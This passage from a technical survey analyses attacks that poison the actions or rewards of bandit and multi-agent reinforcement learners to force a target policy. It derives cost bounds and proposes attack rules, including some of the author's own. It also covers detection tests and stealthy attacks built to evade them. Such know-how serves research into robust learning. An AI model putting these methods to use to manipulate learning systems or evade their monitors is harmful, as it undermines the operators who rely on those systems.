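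How corruption is counted affects how well a learner can defend itself. Liu and colleagues study linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards depend linearly on $d$ features. They compare two measures of total corruption: $C_\infty$ adds up the largest change to any action's reward in each round, while $C$ adds up only the changes to the chosen action's reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is of order $d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{d}\,C_\infty$ under the first measure and $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ under the second. With 100 features, each unit of corruption can thus add on the order of 10 to the regret when measured by $C_\infty$ and 100 when measured by $C$.

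Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why seeing the action helps an attacker when rewards also vary from round to round. To estimate the value of an option it rarely tries, a learner typically divides the observed reward by the probability of trying it. If that probability is 0.01, changing the reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 100. An attacker who sees the action can save its budget for rounds when the learner picks an option it rarely tries. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids dividing by these probabilities, and its regret is again of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ up to logarithmic factors. But it needs $C$ as an input, and a group of agents that does not suspect an attack has no reason to set $C$ above zero.

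### Money, resources and detection

The cost formula can represent several things an attacker might want to limit. For a designer who pays subsidies, it can represent money, though the absolute value treats a tax, which brings money in, like a subsidy. It represents resources less well because it leaves out monitoring and computation. Under replace-and-zero, the attacker has to read every agent's actions indefinitely to catch the occasional deviation. Xu and colleagues note that some earlier attacks need at least as much computation as the learners do.

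Small total changes are also supposed to make an attack hard to detect, which is Xu and colleagues' reason for limiting them. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that limiting the size of changes guarantees no such thing. They study an attacker who replaces the actions of an agent with a fixed policy. The agent knows how the environment normally responds, so it can look for unusual transitions. They measure detectability by the average information each step gives the agent about the attack:

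$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P^{\phi}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the next state without an attack, after the agent chooses $a$ in state $s$, $P^\phi$ is the same distribution under attack, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. If the agent tolerates one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, it takes at least about $\ln(\bar T)/I$ steps on average to detect the attack when $\bar T$ is large, and a standard test achieves this bound.

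By this measure, two changed actions with the same cost can differ greatly. The one-step cooperate-or-defect game has no next state, so agents cannot detect a changed action from transitions. Liu and Lai's experiments use a two-step version in which mutual defection in the initial state leads to one state with probability 0.9, while any other joint action leads there with probability 0.1. If one agent defects, the other cooperates, and the attacker changes "cooperate" to "defect", the divergence is $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76. An agent that knew these probabilities and both chosen actions, and accepted one false alarm per million steps, would need only about eight such changes to detect the attack, since $\ln(10^6)$ is about 13.8. Agents that are still learning the transition probabilities do not have this baseline.

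Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test that needs no baseline. It is for a single learner choosing among $N$ options whose rewards come from fixed distributions. After $n$ tries of an option, the learner draws an interval around the average reward so far, extending on each side by

$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}},$$

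where $\sigma$ describes the noise and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of a false alarm. If no single value lies in all the intervals drawn for an option, the learner concludes that someone has tampered with the rewards. With two options, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a first reward of 1 gives an interval from about 0.69 to 1.31. If the average after 100 tries has dropped to 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. The two don't overlap, so the learner raises the alarm.

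Wang and colleagues find that this test easily detects most existing low-cost attacks on bandits, because these attacks lower the rewards of non-target options partway through learning. The test also limits attackers when the learner uses UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, and the first reward it records exceeds the target option's mean by more than $\beta(1)$. With high probability, an attacker who stays undetected then either fails to make the learner favour the target option or incurs a linear manipulation cost. This limit does not hold for all bandit algorithms, and the paper constructs randomised ones against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds.

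In the cooperate-or-defect game, this test would rank the attack rules differently from the cost formula. Under replace-and-zero, each agent gets 0 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting in every round, whatever its partner does, so the test would find no drift. Under the zero rule, whose cost is less than half as large, the reward for defecting falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the partner learns to defect, and the test could detect that drift. The test could also raise a false alarm, because even without an attacker the reward for cooperating rises from 0.5 to 1 as the partner learns to cooperate. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes fixed reward distributions, which is not the case when other agents are learning.

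*Illusory Attacks* (2022) develops attacks on sequential decision makers that are information-theoretically undetectable even with large manipulation budgets.

A supervisor may instead watch how much reward the agents earn. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls an attack stealthy if it lowers the team's reward by no more than a tolerated amount. Replace-and-zero does badly by this standard. Once both agents have learned to defect, the attack's cost per round falls to zero, but each agent earns 0.1 instead of 1. A supervisor who knew what the team should earn would notice the attack most easily at this stage.

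## White-box attackers and the limits of changing only actions or only rewards

A white-box attacker already knows the game, so a lack of information can't explain any failure. Liu and Lai use this attacker to find out how much an attack can achieve by changing only actions or only rewards.

### What the post-attack game has to look like

An attacker with a fixed rule chooses a post-attack game and relies on the agents to learn it. Liu and Lai require that the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ be the only Nash equilibrium of this game. They also require that no policy that avoids the target joint action in every state be an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

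Making the target an equilibrium is not enough. In the cooperate-or-defect game, an attacker could set both rewards to 0 whenever the agents' choices differ. Mutual defection would then be an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would get 0 instead of 0.1. But mutual cooperation would be one too, and agents that started out cooperating would have no reason to stop.

A unique equilibrium is not enough either, because learning algorithms reach only approximate equilibria in finite time. Suppose defecting earns a reward 0.001 higher than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, but agents that stop learning at an accuracy of 0.01 may cooperate in every round. V-learning needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, so a margin ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

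The requirement on approximate equilibria is still fairly loose. Liu and Lai describe it as keeping every approximate equilibrium close to the target, but it allows a policy that plays the target joint action in one state and avoids it in all others.

### Changing only actions

Liu and Lai prove in Theorem 1 that, for some games and target policies, no Markov attack strategy that changes only actions can meet these requirements and be both efficient and successful. Their proof uses the cooperate-or-defect game with mutual defection as the target.

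The two agents always have the same mean reward in this game, and replacing their actions cannot change that. Let $r_{CC}$, $r_{CD}$, $r_{DC}$ and $r_{DD}$ be their shared mean rewards after the attack for each pair of choices, with agent 1's choice first. Each is an average of entries in the original table, so none can be below 0.1.

1. Mutual cooperation never plays the target joint action, so some agent must gain more than $\epsilon$ by defecting. If this is agent 1, then $r_{DC} > r_{CC} + \epsilon$.
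2. The pair in which agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates doesn't play the target joint action either. Agent 1 would lose by going back to cooperating, so agent 2 must gain by defecting, and $r_{DD} > r_{DC} + \epsilon$.
3. Together, these give $r_{DD} > r_{CC} + 2\epsilon \ge 0.1 + 2\epsilon$.

If agent 2 gains in step 1, the same argument works with the roles reversed. The true reward for mutual defection is 0.1, so the attacker has to replace actions even when both agents defect. Changing both actions raises each agent's reward by 0.9 and changing one raises it by 0.4, so a changed action adds at most 0.45 on average. The attacker therefore changes at least $2\epsilon/0.45$, or about $4.4\epsilon$, actions per round once the agents comply. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 44,000 changed actions per million rounds, and this rate never falls as the game continues.

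Mutual defection has the lowest reward in the table, so an attacker who does not change the rewards cannot punish the agents with anything lower. The most it can do is send mutual defection to the environment whatever the agents choose. Every choice then gives a reward of 0.1, and the agents have no reason to prefer one to another.

### Changing only rewards

Reward poisoning succeeds in this one-step game because the attacker can lower a cooperator's reward to 0. Theorem 2 shows that it can fail in a two-step game, even for a white-box attacker, if mean rewards must stay between 0 and 1. That game has three states, and the two agents again have equal mean rewards.

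| | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (first step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| State 2 (second step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| State 3 (second step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Mutual defection in state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. Any other joint action reverses these probabilities. The attacker wants both agents to defect in every state.

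Suppose the attacker leaves the target's second-step rewards unchanged. An agent's expected second-step reward is then $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ after mutual defection at the first step, and $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ after any other joint action. The attacker can reduce the first-step reward for cooperating only to 0, so the reward for mutual defection in state 1 must be at least $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$. Its original reward is 0.2, so the attacker would have to add 0.44 to each agent's reward in every episode, and the cost would grow linearly with the number of episodes.

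Liu and Lai also let the attacker change the target's second-step rewards by up to 0.1, and find that the first-step reward must still be at least 0.48. Larger second-step changes reduce the attack cost, but it still grows linearly with the number of episodes. If the attacker lowers the reward for mutual defection in state 3 from 0.9 to 0.35, defecting throughout and cooperating at the first step both earn 0.325. Agents who follow the target reach state 3 in one episode in ten, so this change costs 0.055 per agent per episode. No other combination of fixed changes costs less, so the minimum for two agents is 0.11 per episode, or 110,000 over a million episodes.

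Rangi and colleagues had already found both limits for a single agent. Their example has two states, two steps and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Switching gives a reward of 1 in both states, while staying gives 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, which gives a total of 0.5 from state 1. If the attacker changes only rewards, it can cut the reward for switching to 0, but the agent can still get more than 0.5 by switching to state 2 and then staying there for 0.6. If the attacker changes only actions, it can turn "switch" into "stay", but both choices then give 0.5, so at best the agent is indifferent between them.

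As in Liu and Lai's examples, the obstacles are a target that is already the worst option and a deviation that leads to a better state. However, Rangi and colleagues assume that the attacker never interferes with target actions, whereas Liu and Lai allow such interference and show that it makes the attack cost linear. The assumption matters if every episode starts in state 1. An agent that always stays then never reaches state 2, so without the assumption an attacker could lower the reward for staying in state 2 at no lasting cost, and the target would beat every alternative.

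### Payoffs that change over time

Liu and Lai's two theorems concern attack rules that stay the same across episodes, whereas Ma and colleagues let the designer change the payoffs from round to round.

Ma and colleagues use a fixed "interior design" when the target joint action's payoffs are at least $\rho$ from both ends of the allowed range. If $d$ of the $M$ players choose their target action, each of them gets the target payoff plus $\rho(1 - d/M)$, and each of the others gets the target payoff minus $\rho d/M$. When everyone complies, the payoffs are unchanged. Switching to the target action always gains a player $\rho(1 - 1/M)$, whatever the others do. In the cooperate-or-defect game with $\rho = 0.1$, a lone defector would get 0.15, a lone cooperator 0.05, and both agents 0.1 otherwise, so the margin would be 0.05. In their prisoner's dilemma experiment, where the designer wants both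 prisoners to stay silent, both did so in 85% of rounds in runs of 10,000 rounds and in 99% in runs of 10 million.

If a target payoff lies at the edge of the range, a fixed design has no room on one side. The boundary design therefore mixes two games. In the source game, the designer has moved the target's payoffs away from the edge and made the target actions dominant. In the destination game, every joint action pays what the target truly pays. In round $t$, the source game has weight

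$$w_t = t^{\alpha + \epsilon - 1},$$

where $T^\alpha$ is the order of the players' regret and $\epsilon$ is a number the designer picks, unrelated to the accuracy of an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with rock and paper as the target, the player who has to choose rock truly gets $-1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, that player gets 0 in the first round, $-0.75$ in round 1,000 and $-0.96$ in round 10 million. The margin in favour of rock falls from 0.5 to 0.13 and then 0.02.

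The margin shrinks toward zero, but the players still learn the target. A player who deviates in round $t$ loses some constant times $w_t$, and since the weight only falls, every deviation loses at least that constant times $w_T$. If a player's total regret is of order $T^\alpha$, the number of deviations is at most of order $T^\alpha / T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1} = T^{1-\epsilon}$. The designer's cost on the target joint action adds up to order $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}$. Both are sublinear if $\epsilon$ is below $1 - \alpha$, and choosing $\epsilon = (1-\alpha)/2$ makes them grow at the same rate.

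The players' regret guarantee has to hold when payoffs change every round, as it does for EXP3.P. The mediator's total spending also has to keep growing. Zhang and colleagues show that for any fixed total budget $B$, players can stay in a worse equilibrium in all but $2B + B^2$ rounds while their regret never exceeds $2\sqrt{T}$. In one-step games, the mediator's average payment per round can still shrink towards zero, in proportion to the square root of the players' average regret. For players with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the total payment is then of order $T^{3/4}$, the same as for the boundary design.

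### A way around Theorem 1

The same idea works for action poisoning. The argument below applies the boundary design's method to the game in the proof of Theorem 1. Neither Liu and Lai nor Ma and colleagues make this argument.

Let $w_t = t^{-1/4}$, and suppose the attacker changes only actions, by this rule:

- If both agents defect, send mutual cooperation to the environment with probability $w_t$, and otherwise leave the actions alone.
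- If exactly one agent defects, send mutual cooperation with probability $w_t/2$, and otherwise mutual defection.
- If both cooperate, send mutual defection.

The environment receives only mutual cooperation, which gives each agent a reward of 1, or mutual defection, which gives each 0.1. Each agent's mean reward is therefore $0.1 + 0.9w_t$ if both defect, $0.1 + 0.45w_t$ if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Defecting raises an agent's mean reward by $0.45w_t$ whatever the other agent does.

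Suppose each agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, even when payoffs change every round. Each cooperation costs the agent at least $0.45\,T^{-1/4}$, so it cooperates at most $2.2\,C\,T^{3/4}$ times on average, and Loss1 is at most $4.4\,C\,T^{3/4}$. In rounds with at least one cooperator, the attacker changes exactly as many actions as there are cooperators, which adds up to Loss1. In rounds of mutual defection, it changes two actions with probability $w_t$. In expectation,

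$$\mathrm{Cost} \le \mathrm{Loss1} + 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} t^{-1/4} \le \mathrm{Loss1} + \tfrac{8}{3}\,T^{3/4}.$$

Loss and cost are both sublinear, so the attack is efficient and successful. The table gives these upper limits for $C = 1$.

| Rounds | Chance of a swap in the last round | Share of rounds in which an agent cooperates | Changed actions per round, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2% | 7.0% | 0.22 |
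| 100 million | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.071 |
| 10 billion | 0.32% | 0.70% | 0.022 |

This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the rule depends on the round number and so is not a Markov attack strategy. It also violates the requirement about approximate equilibria, because mutual cooperation is a $0.45w_t$-approximate CCE in round $t$, and $0.45w_t$ eventually falls below any fixed $\epsilon$. So the theorem's limit comes from the fixed rule and the fixed margin, not from action poisoning itself.

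The attack is slow, and after a million rounds its cost can be about ten times the replace-and-zero rule's limit of 22,000 against agents with the same regret. It also has no guarantee against algorithms such as UCB1, whose regret bounds assume fixed reward distributions. An attacker who doesn't know the agents' regret rate could use $w_t = 1/\ln t$ from the third round on. This is enough for any regret of order $T^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ below 1, but the attacker would still change up to 0.16 actions per round of mutual defection after a million rounds and 0.10 after a billion.

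### Why this does not get around Theorem 2

In the cooperate-or-defect game, an attacker who leaves mutual defection alone can make it tie with the alternatives, and an arbitrarily small incentive then breaks the tie. In the three-state game, the target still falls short by 0.44 after the attacker has done everything it can at zero attack cost. If the attack cost on the target shrinks towards zero, agents who kept defecting would eventually lose nearly 0.44 per episode compared with cooperating at the first step. Their regret would be linear, so no-regret learners do not keep defecting.

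An attacker with memory can do better, though this observation also goes beyond Liu and Lai's paper. Suppose that once an agent deviates, the attacker sets all that agent's rewards to 0 until the episode ends. An agent that cooperates at the first step then earns nothing, even if it reaches state 3, while an agent that always defects earns 0.38 if the other does too. The attacker never changes a compliant agent's rewards. This attack strategy is not Markov, because the reward in state 3 depends on what happened a step earlier.

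Whether the attack works depends on how the agents learn. Each agent has eight deterministic policies, which each assign one action to each of the three states. Always defecting beats each of the other seven by at least 0.01 per episode, whatever the other agent does. A no-regret bandit algorithm that treats the eight policies as its options would therefore learn to defect, with sublinear attack loss and cost. But V-learning keeps a single value estimate for state 3, which averages the 0.9 from visits after defecting with the 0 from visits after cooperating. As cooperation becomes rare, the estimate drifts back towards 0.9, and cooperating at the first step looks attractive again.

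### When changing one signal is enough

Liu and Lai also give conditions under which a fixed rule succeeds with one kind of change. For action poisoning, their Condition 1 requires that in every state and at every step, some joint action is worse for every agent than following the target policy:

$$V^{\pi^\dagger}_{i,h}(s) > Q^{\pi^\dagger}_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

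Among these joint actions, the attacker chooses as the punishment the one that maximizes the smallest loss among the agents. If all agents choose their target actions, the attacker does nothing. If $n$ of the $m$ agents choose other actions, it sends the punishment to the environment with probability $n/(2m)$ and the target joint action otherwise. This rule is called the $d$-portion attack.

Suppose the target in the cooperate-or-defect game is for agent 1 to cooperate and agent 2 to defect, which gives each agent a reward of 0.5. Without an attack, agent 2 would rather cooperate and get 1. The attacker can use mutual defection, which gives each agent 0.1, as the punishment. If one agent departs from the target, the environment receives mutual defection a quarter of the time, and each agent's mean reward is 0.4. If both depart, it is 0.3. Departing lowers an agent's mean reward by 0.1 whatever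 the other does, so the target is the only equilibrium.

Theorem 3 extends this to several steps. Under the $d$-portion attack, the target policy is an equilibrium, and it is the only one if it can reach every state at every step. Theorem 4 bounds the loss and cost. Let $\mathcal{R}(T)$ be a sublinear bound on each agent's regret and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest loss that the punishment causes any agent in any state. Then

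$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss1}] \le \frac{2m^2\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le \frac{2m^3\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

In the example, with regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, the bounds are 20,000 for the loss and 40,000 for the cost.

Theorem 4 also assumes that, at each step, the smallest loss from the punishment is at least as large as the sum of the largest losses at all later steps. This keeps other agents' later deviations from outweighing what an agent loses by deviating now. The assumption is very restrictive in long episodes because the losses must roughly double with each step back from the end. With 20 steps, the loss at the first step must be at least $2^{18}$, or 262,144, times the loss at the last. An episode's total reward is at most 20, so $\Delta_{\min}$ is below 0.0001, and with regret of 1,000 the bound on Loss1 exceeds 80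 million.

Condition 1 is sufficient but not necessary. It never holds in a two-agent zero-sum game, where anything worse for one agent is better for the other, yet action poisoning can work there if the attacker punishes each agent separately. For example, the attacker may want both players to choose rock in rock-paper-scissors. If only player 1 chooses something else, the attacker can send rock for player 1 and paper for player 2, so that player 1 loses. If only player 2 does, it can send the reverse, and if both do, it can send rock for both. Each player then does better by choosing rock, which gives a tie instead of a loss if the opponent also chooses rock, and a win instead of a tie if the opponent doesn't.

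For reward poisoning, Condition 2 requires that the target's reward in every state and at every step satisfies

$$R_{i,h}(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \eta + (H-h)\,\Delta_R$$

for some fixed $\eta > 0$, where $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards in the game. The $\eta$-gap attack leaves the rewards alone if all agents comply. If any agent deviates, each compliant agent receives the reward it would have got had everyone complied, and each deviating agent receives that reward minus $\eta + (H-h)\Delta_R$. A deviation can improve later rewards by at most $\Delta_R$ in each of the $H-h$ remaining steps, so the attacker deducts the whole possible gain in advance and $\eta$ on top. Condition 2 guarantees that the result is not negative.

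Complying is then each agent's best response to any behaviour of the others, and the target policy is again the unique equilibrium if it can reach every state at every step (Theorem 5). The expected Loss1 is at most $m\mathcal{R}(T)/\eta$ and the expected cost is at most $m^2\mathcal{R}(T)/\eta$ (Theorem 6). These bounds hold without any assumption about how losses shrink over the episode.

Condition 2 is easy to meet in a one-step game, where it only requires target rewards of at least $\eta$. In a 20-step game, a target reward of at most 1 must be at least 19 times the range of rewards, so all mean rewards must lie within about 0.05 of each other. In the three-state game, $\Delta_R$ is 0.9, and mutual defection gives a reward of only 0.2 at the first step. Liu and Lai acknowledge that both conditions may be too strict for practice, so they turn to an attack that changes both actions and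 rewards.

### An exact test for a single agent

The two conditions indicate when certain attacks work, but not when every attack fails. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues settle this for reward poisoning against one agent in a linear Markov decision process, a single-agent environment whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ features. Their test is a convex program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve reliably. It looks for altered reward parameters that make the target action better than every other action by as large a margin as possible, subject to three constraints:

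- The margin must hold in every state that the target policy visits, counting both immediate and later rewards.
- In those states, the altered reward for the target action must equal the true reward, so that the attacker pays nothing when the agent complies.
- The vector of reward parameters must have length at most $\sqrt{d}$ at each step, which limits how extreme the altered rewards can be.

The attacker can make the agent learn the target policy at sublinear cost exactly when the largest margin is positive. In that case, the attacker gives the altered rewards whenever the agent deviates from the target, and any no-regret learner deviates only $o(T)$ times. The proof of the converse uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear environments. If a sublinear-cost attack on LSVI-UCB succeeded, the algorithm's estimates would give reward parameters with a margin of at least zero, so no such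 attack can succeed when the largest margin is negative.

The tabular setting is a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair. For Rangi and colleagues' example, the program gives a margin of $-0.1$, which is the 0.5 earned by always staying minus the 0.6 earned by switching first.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classify a margin of exactly zero as robust, but their proof for this case covers only attackers who choose from the altered rewards in the program. It doesn't cover a vanishing bonus for the target action, as in the boundary design. Such a bonus can break a tie at sublinear cost against learners whose guarantees hold for changing payoffs, so whether a zero margin is robust depends on whether the attacker can vary the rule over time.

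They tested the program on three simulated control tasks, using a learned linear approximation of each. The approximation differs from one training run to the next, so the same task can come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust environments and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

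| | Vulnerable: cost grew sublinearly | Vulnerable: agent learned the target | Robust: cost did not grow sublinearly | Robust: agent did not learn the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was more reliable when it predicted that the attack would succeed than when it predicted robustness. Depending on the task and the measure, the attack still worked in 5% to 12% of the environments the test had classified as robust. Some errors are expected because the guarantee applies to the linear approximation, not the original task.

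### What a test for games would need

To extend the test to games, one can hold all agents but one at the target policy, test the remaining agent's single-agent problem, and repeat this for each agent. If every test succeeds, an attacker can make the target an equilibrium in which any agent that deviates alone gets a lower return. The target may still not be the only equilibrium, because agents may deviate together.

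Suppose in the three-state game only mutual cooperation makes state 3 likely, and the agents stay in state 2 or 3 for two steps instead of one. The attacker sets cooperators' rewards to 0. An agent that cooperates alone at the first step loses its 0.2 and gains nothing later, so always defecting is an equilibrium. But if both agents cooperate at the first step and defect afterwards, each expects $2 \times 0.82 = 1.64$. An agent that defected at the first step would get at most 1 immediately and 0.36 later. Cooperating at the first step and defecting afterwards is therefore also an equilibrium, and no fixed reward rule that leaves rewards for the target joint actions unchanged can remove it. Testing each agent separately would not detect this second equilibrium.

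Later work on installing equilibria deals with uniqueness directly but measures cost differently. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies zero-sum Markov games in which a designer edits the reward function. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for making a target policy, which may be randomised, the unique equilibrium in every state. Its algorithm solves a convex problem with linear constraints and then randomly perturbs the solution, which gives a near-optimal modification cost.

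*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step games whose payoffs must come from a finite list, such as win, tie and loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer can make a chosen joint action the unique equilibrium exactly when the list has at least three values. Three are needed because the first player's payoff there must be higher than what it gets by deviating and lower than what it gets when the opponent deviates. In general-sum games, two values are enough to make every target action dominant. Because neighbouring values on the list are a fixed distance apart, the paper's algorithm finds the exact lowest-cost redesign.

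This paper defines cost as the total change to the payoff table, which can hide a difference that matters to an attacker who incurs a cost every round. One example starts from this table of the first player's payoffs. The target is the top-left cell, and the permitted values are $-1$, 0, 1 and 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

Raising the top-left payoff to 1 or lowering the bottom-left payoff to $-1$ makes the target the unique equilibrium, and each changes the table by 1. Under Liu and Lai's measure, raising the target's payoff adds to the attack cost in every round in which the players comply, while lowering the other payoff adds to it only when the first player deviates.

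## Gray-box and black-box attackers who change both actions and rewards

White-box attackers who can change only actions or only rewards sometimes fail, however much they know. Liu and Lai's gray-box attacker changes both. It succeeds without knowing the game, provided that it has a target policy whose rewards are positive. Its rule, the mixed attack, treats each agent separately at every step:

- If the agent chose its target action, the attacker leaves the action and the reward alone.
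- If the agent chose anything else, the attacker sends the target action to the environment instead and gives the agent a reward of 0.

When the target is mutual defection in the cooperate-or-defect game, this is the replace-and-zero rule, which Rangi and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a single learner.

### Why the attacker can do without the game

Under the mixed attack, the attacker replaces any agent's action that differs from its target, so the environment receives the target joint action at every step. The next state therefore follows the distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s, \pi^\dagger_h(s))$ whatever the agents choose. The attacker doesn't need to know this distribution, because it never has to predict where a deviation would lead.

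Reward poisoning failed in the three-state game because cooperating at the first step led to a better state. Under the mixed attack it leads to the same states as defecting, with the same probabilities. An agent that deviates gives up its reward for that step and gains nothing later. In the post-attack game, agent $i$'s Q-function is

$$\tilde Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{1}\left(a_i = \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s)\right) R_{i,h}(s,\pi^\dagger_h(s)) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,\pi^\dagger_h(s))}\left[\tilde V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s')\right].$$

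The other agents' actions don't affect the right-hand side, so complying is agent $i$'s best response to anything they do. Theorem 7 states that the target policy is therefore the only Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof of uniqueness assumes that the target policy can reach every state at every step, but the theorem's statement omits this condition. The omission matters little here, because the attack keeps the agents on the target policy's path, and their behaviour in states they never visit adds nothing to the attacker's loss.

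The formula also allows a weaker assumption about the agents. Liu and Lai require each agent to have sublinear regret in any Markov game, which can be exponentially hard when the other agents are hostile. But the attacker only needs the agents to have low regret in the post-attack game, where an agent's choice affects only its own immediate reward. Each state and step is then a separate bandit problem with fixed reward distributions, which standard algorithms solve easily.

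The attacker still needs to know the target action of every agent in every state it encounters, and that 0 is the lowest reward the agents could plausibly receive. It also relies on the target's rewards being positive, which a gray-box attacker can't check before the attack begins.

### The bounds on loss and cost

Theorem 8 bounds both totals. Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest mean reward any agent gets for the target joint action in any state at any step.

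1. Compare agent $i$'s policy in one episode with the target policy, holding the other agents fixed. The target policy earns more by exactly the rewards that the agent forfeited when it deviated, which is at least $R_{\min}$ per deviation.
2. Add up the episodes. The best fixed policy in hindsight does at least as well as the target policy, so the total forfeited is at most agent $i$'s regret, and the regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$. The agent therefore deviates at most $\mathcal{R}(T)/R_{\min}$ times on average.
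3. Add up the $m$ agents. Each deviation costs the attacker 1 for the changed action and at most 1 for the changed reward.

This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss1}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

With two agents, $R_{\min} = 0.1$ and regret of exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the bounds are $20\sqrt{T}$ for the loss and $40\sqrt{T}$ for the cost.

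| Total steps $T$ | Bound on loss | Share of steps | Bound on cost | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 40,000 | 0.04 |
| 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 1% | 80,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2% | 400,000 | 0.004 |

Because of the factor of 20, the loss falls to 1% of steps after 4 million steps instead of 10,000.

The cost bound can be tightened. After the attacker corrects a deviation, the environment gives the agent its target reward, and the attacker takes it away. The total change in an agent's rewards therefore equals, on average, the total the agent forfeited, which is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$. This makes the cost at most $m\,\mathcal{R}(T)(1 + 1/R_{\min})$, or $22\sqrt{T}$ in the example.

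The mixed attack's cost bound also grows more slowly with the number of agents $m$ than those of the white-box attacks. It is proportional to $m$, because when an agent deviates, the attacker changes only that agent's signals. The bounds for the $\eta$-gap and $d$-portion attacks grow like $m^2$ and $m^3$. With ten agents and a margin of 0.1 in each case, the bound is 200 times the regret for the mixed attack, 1,000 times for the $\eta$-gap attack and 20,000 times for the $d$-portion attack.

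### When the target pays almost nothing

The attacker can punish an agent only by setting its reward to 0, so the agent's only incentive to comply is the true reward of the target action. Both bounds grow in proportion to $1/R_{\min}$ as $R_{\min}$ falls. In the example, the loss bound falls to 1% of steps after 4 million steps if $R_{\min}$ is 0.1, after 400 million if it is 0.01, and after 40 billion if it is 0.001. At $R_{\min} = 0$, some agent is indifferent between complying and deviating in some state, and the guarantee no longer holds.

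An attacker who wants to hurt the agents as much as possible will tend to choose targets with low rewards, which take the longest to teach. A target with rewards of at least 0.9 everywhere would reach the 1% mark after about 50,000 steps.

The bound can also be too pessimistic, because a single low-reward state can determine $R_{\min}$ even if the agents rarely visit it. The derivation limits the total reward the agents lose by deviating, so deviations in high-reward states are rarer than the bound implies.

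If the target's reward is exactly 0, the attacker could break the tie with a shrinking bonus like the one in Ma and colleagues' boundary design. A bonus of $t^{-1/4}$ at step $t$ would keep loss and cost at order $T^{3/4}$ against agents with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, even when rewards change over time. Neither paper combines the two methods.

### Why the cost cannot fall below order √T

Many standard learning algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, and the mixed attack's cost against them is of the same order. Rangi and colleagues argue that no attack can succeed against all such learners at a lower-order cost. Their argument uses BARBAR-RL, the corruption-resistant learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C^2$. Without an attack, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, so it is one of the learners the attack is supposed to defeat. If the attacker spends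 less than order $\sqrt{T}$, BARBAR-RL's regret stays sublinear. The attack therefore fails, because a learner that followed a suboptimal target policy nearly all the time would have regret proportional to $T$.

Suppose the target policy earns 0.4 less per episode than the best policy. A learner that follows the target policy for a million episodes has regret of 400,000, and $C^2$ reaches this size only when $C$ is about 630.

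The argument rules out a lower-cost attack that works on every learner of this class, but some learners, such as UCB-H, are easier to manipulate. Liu and Lai do not prove a lower bound for games. However, a game whose agents do not affect each other is $m$ copies of the single-agent problem, so the same argument gives a cost of at least order $m\sqrt{T}$ for such a game.

### What robust learners change

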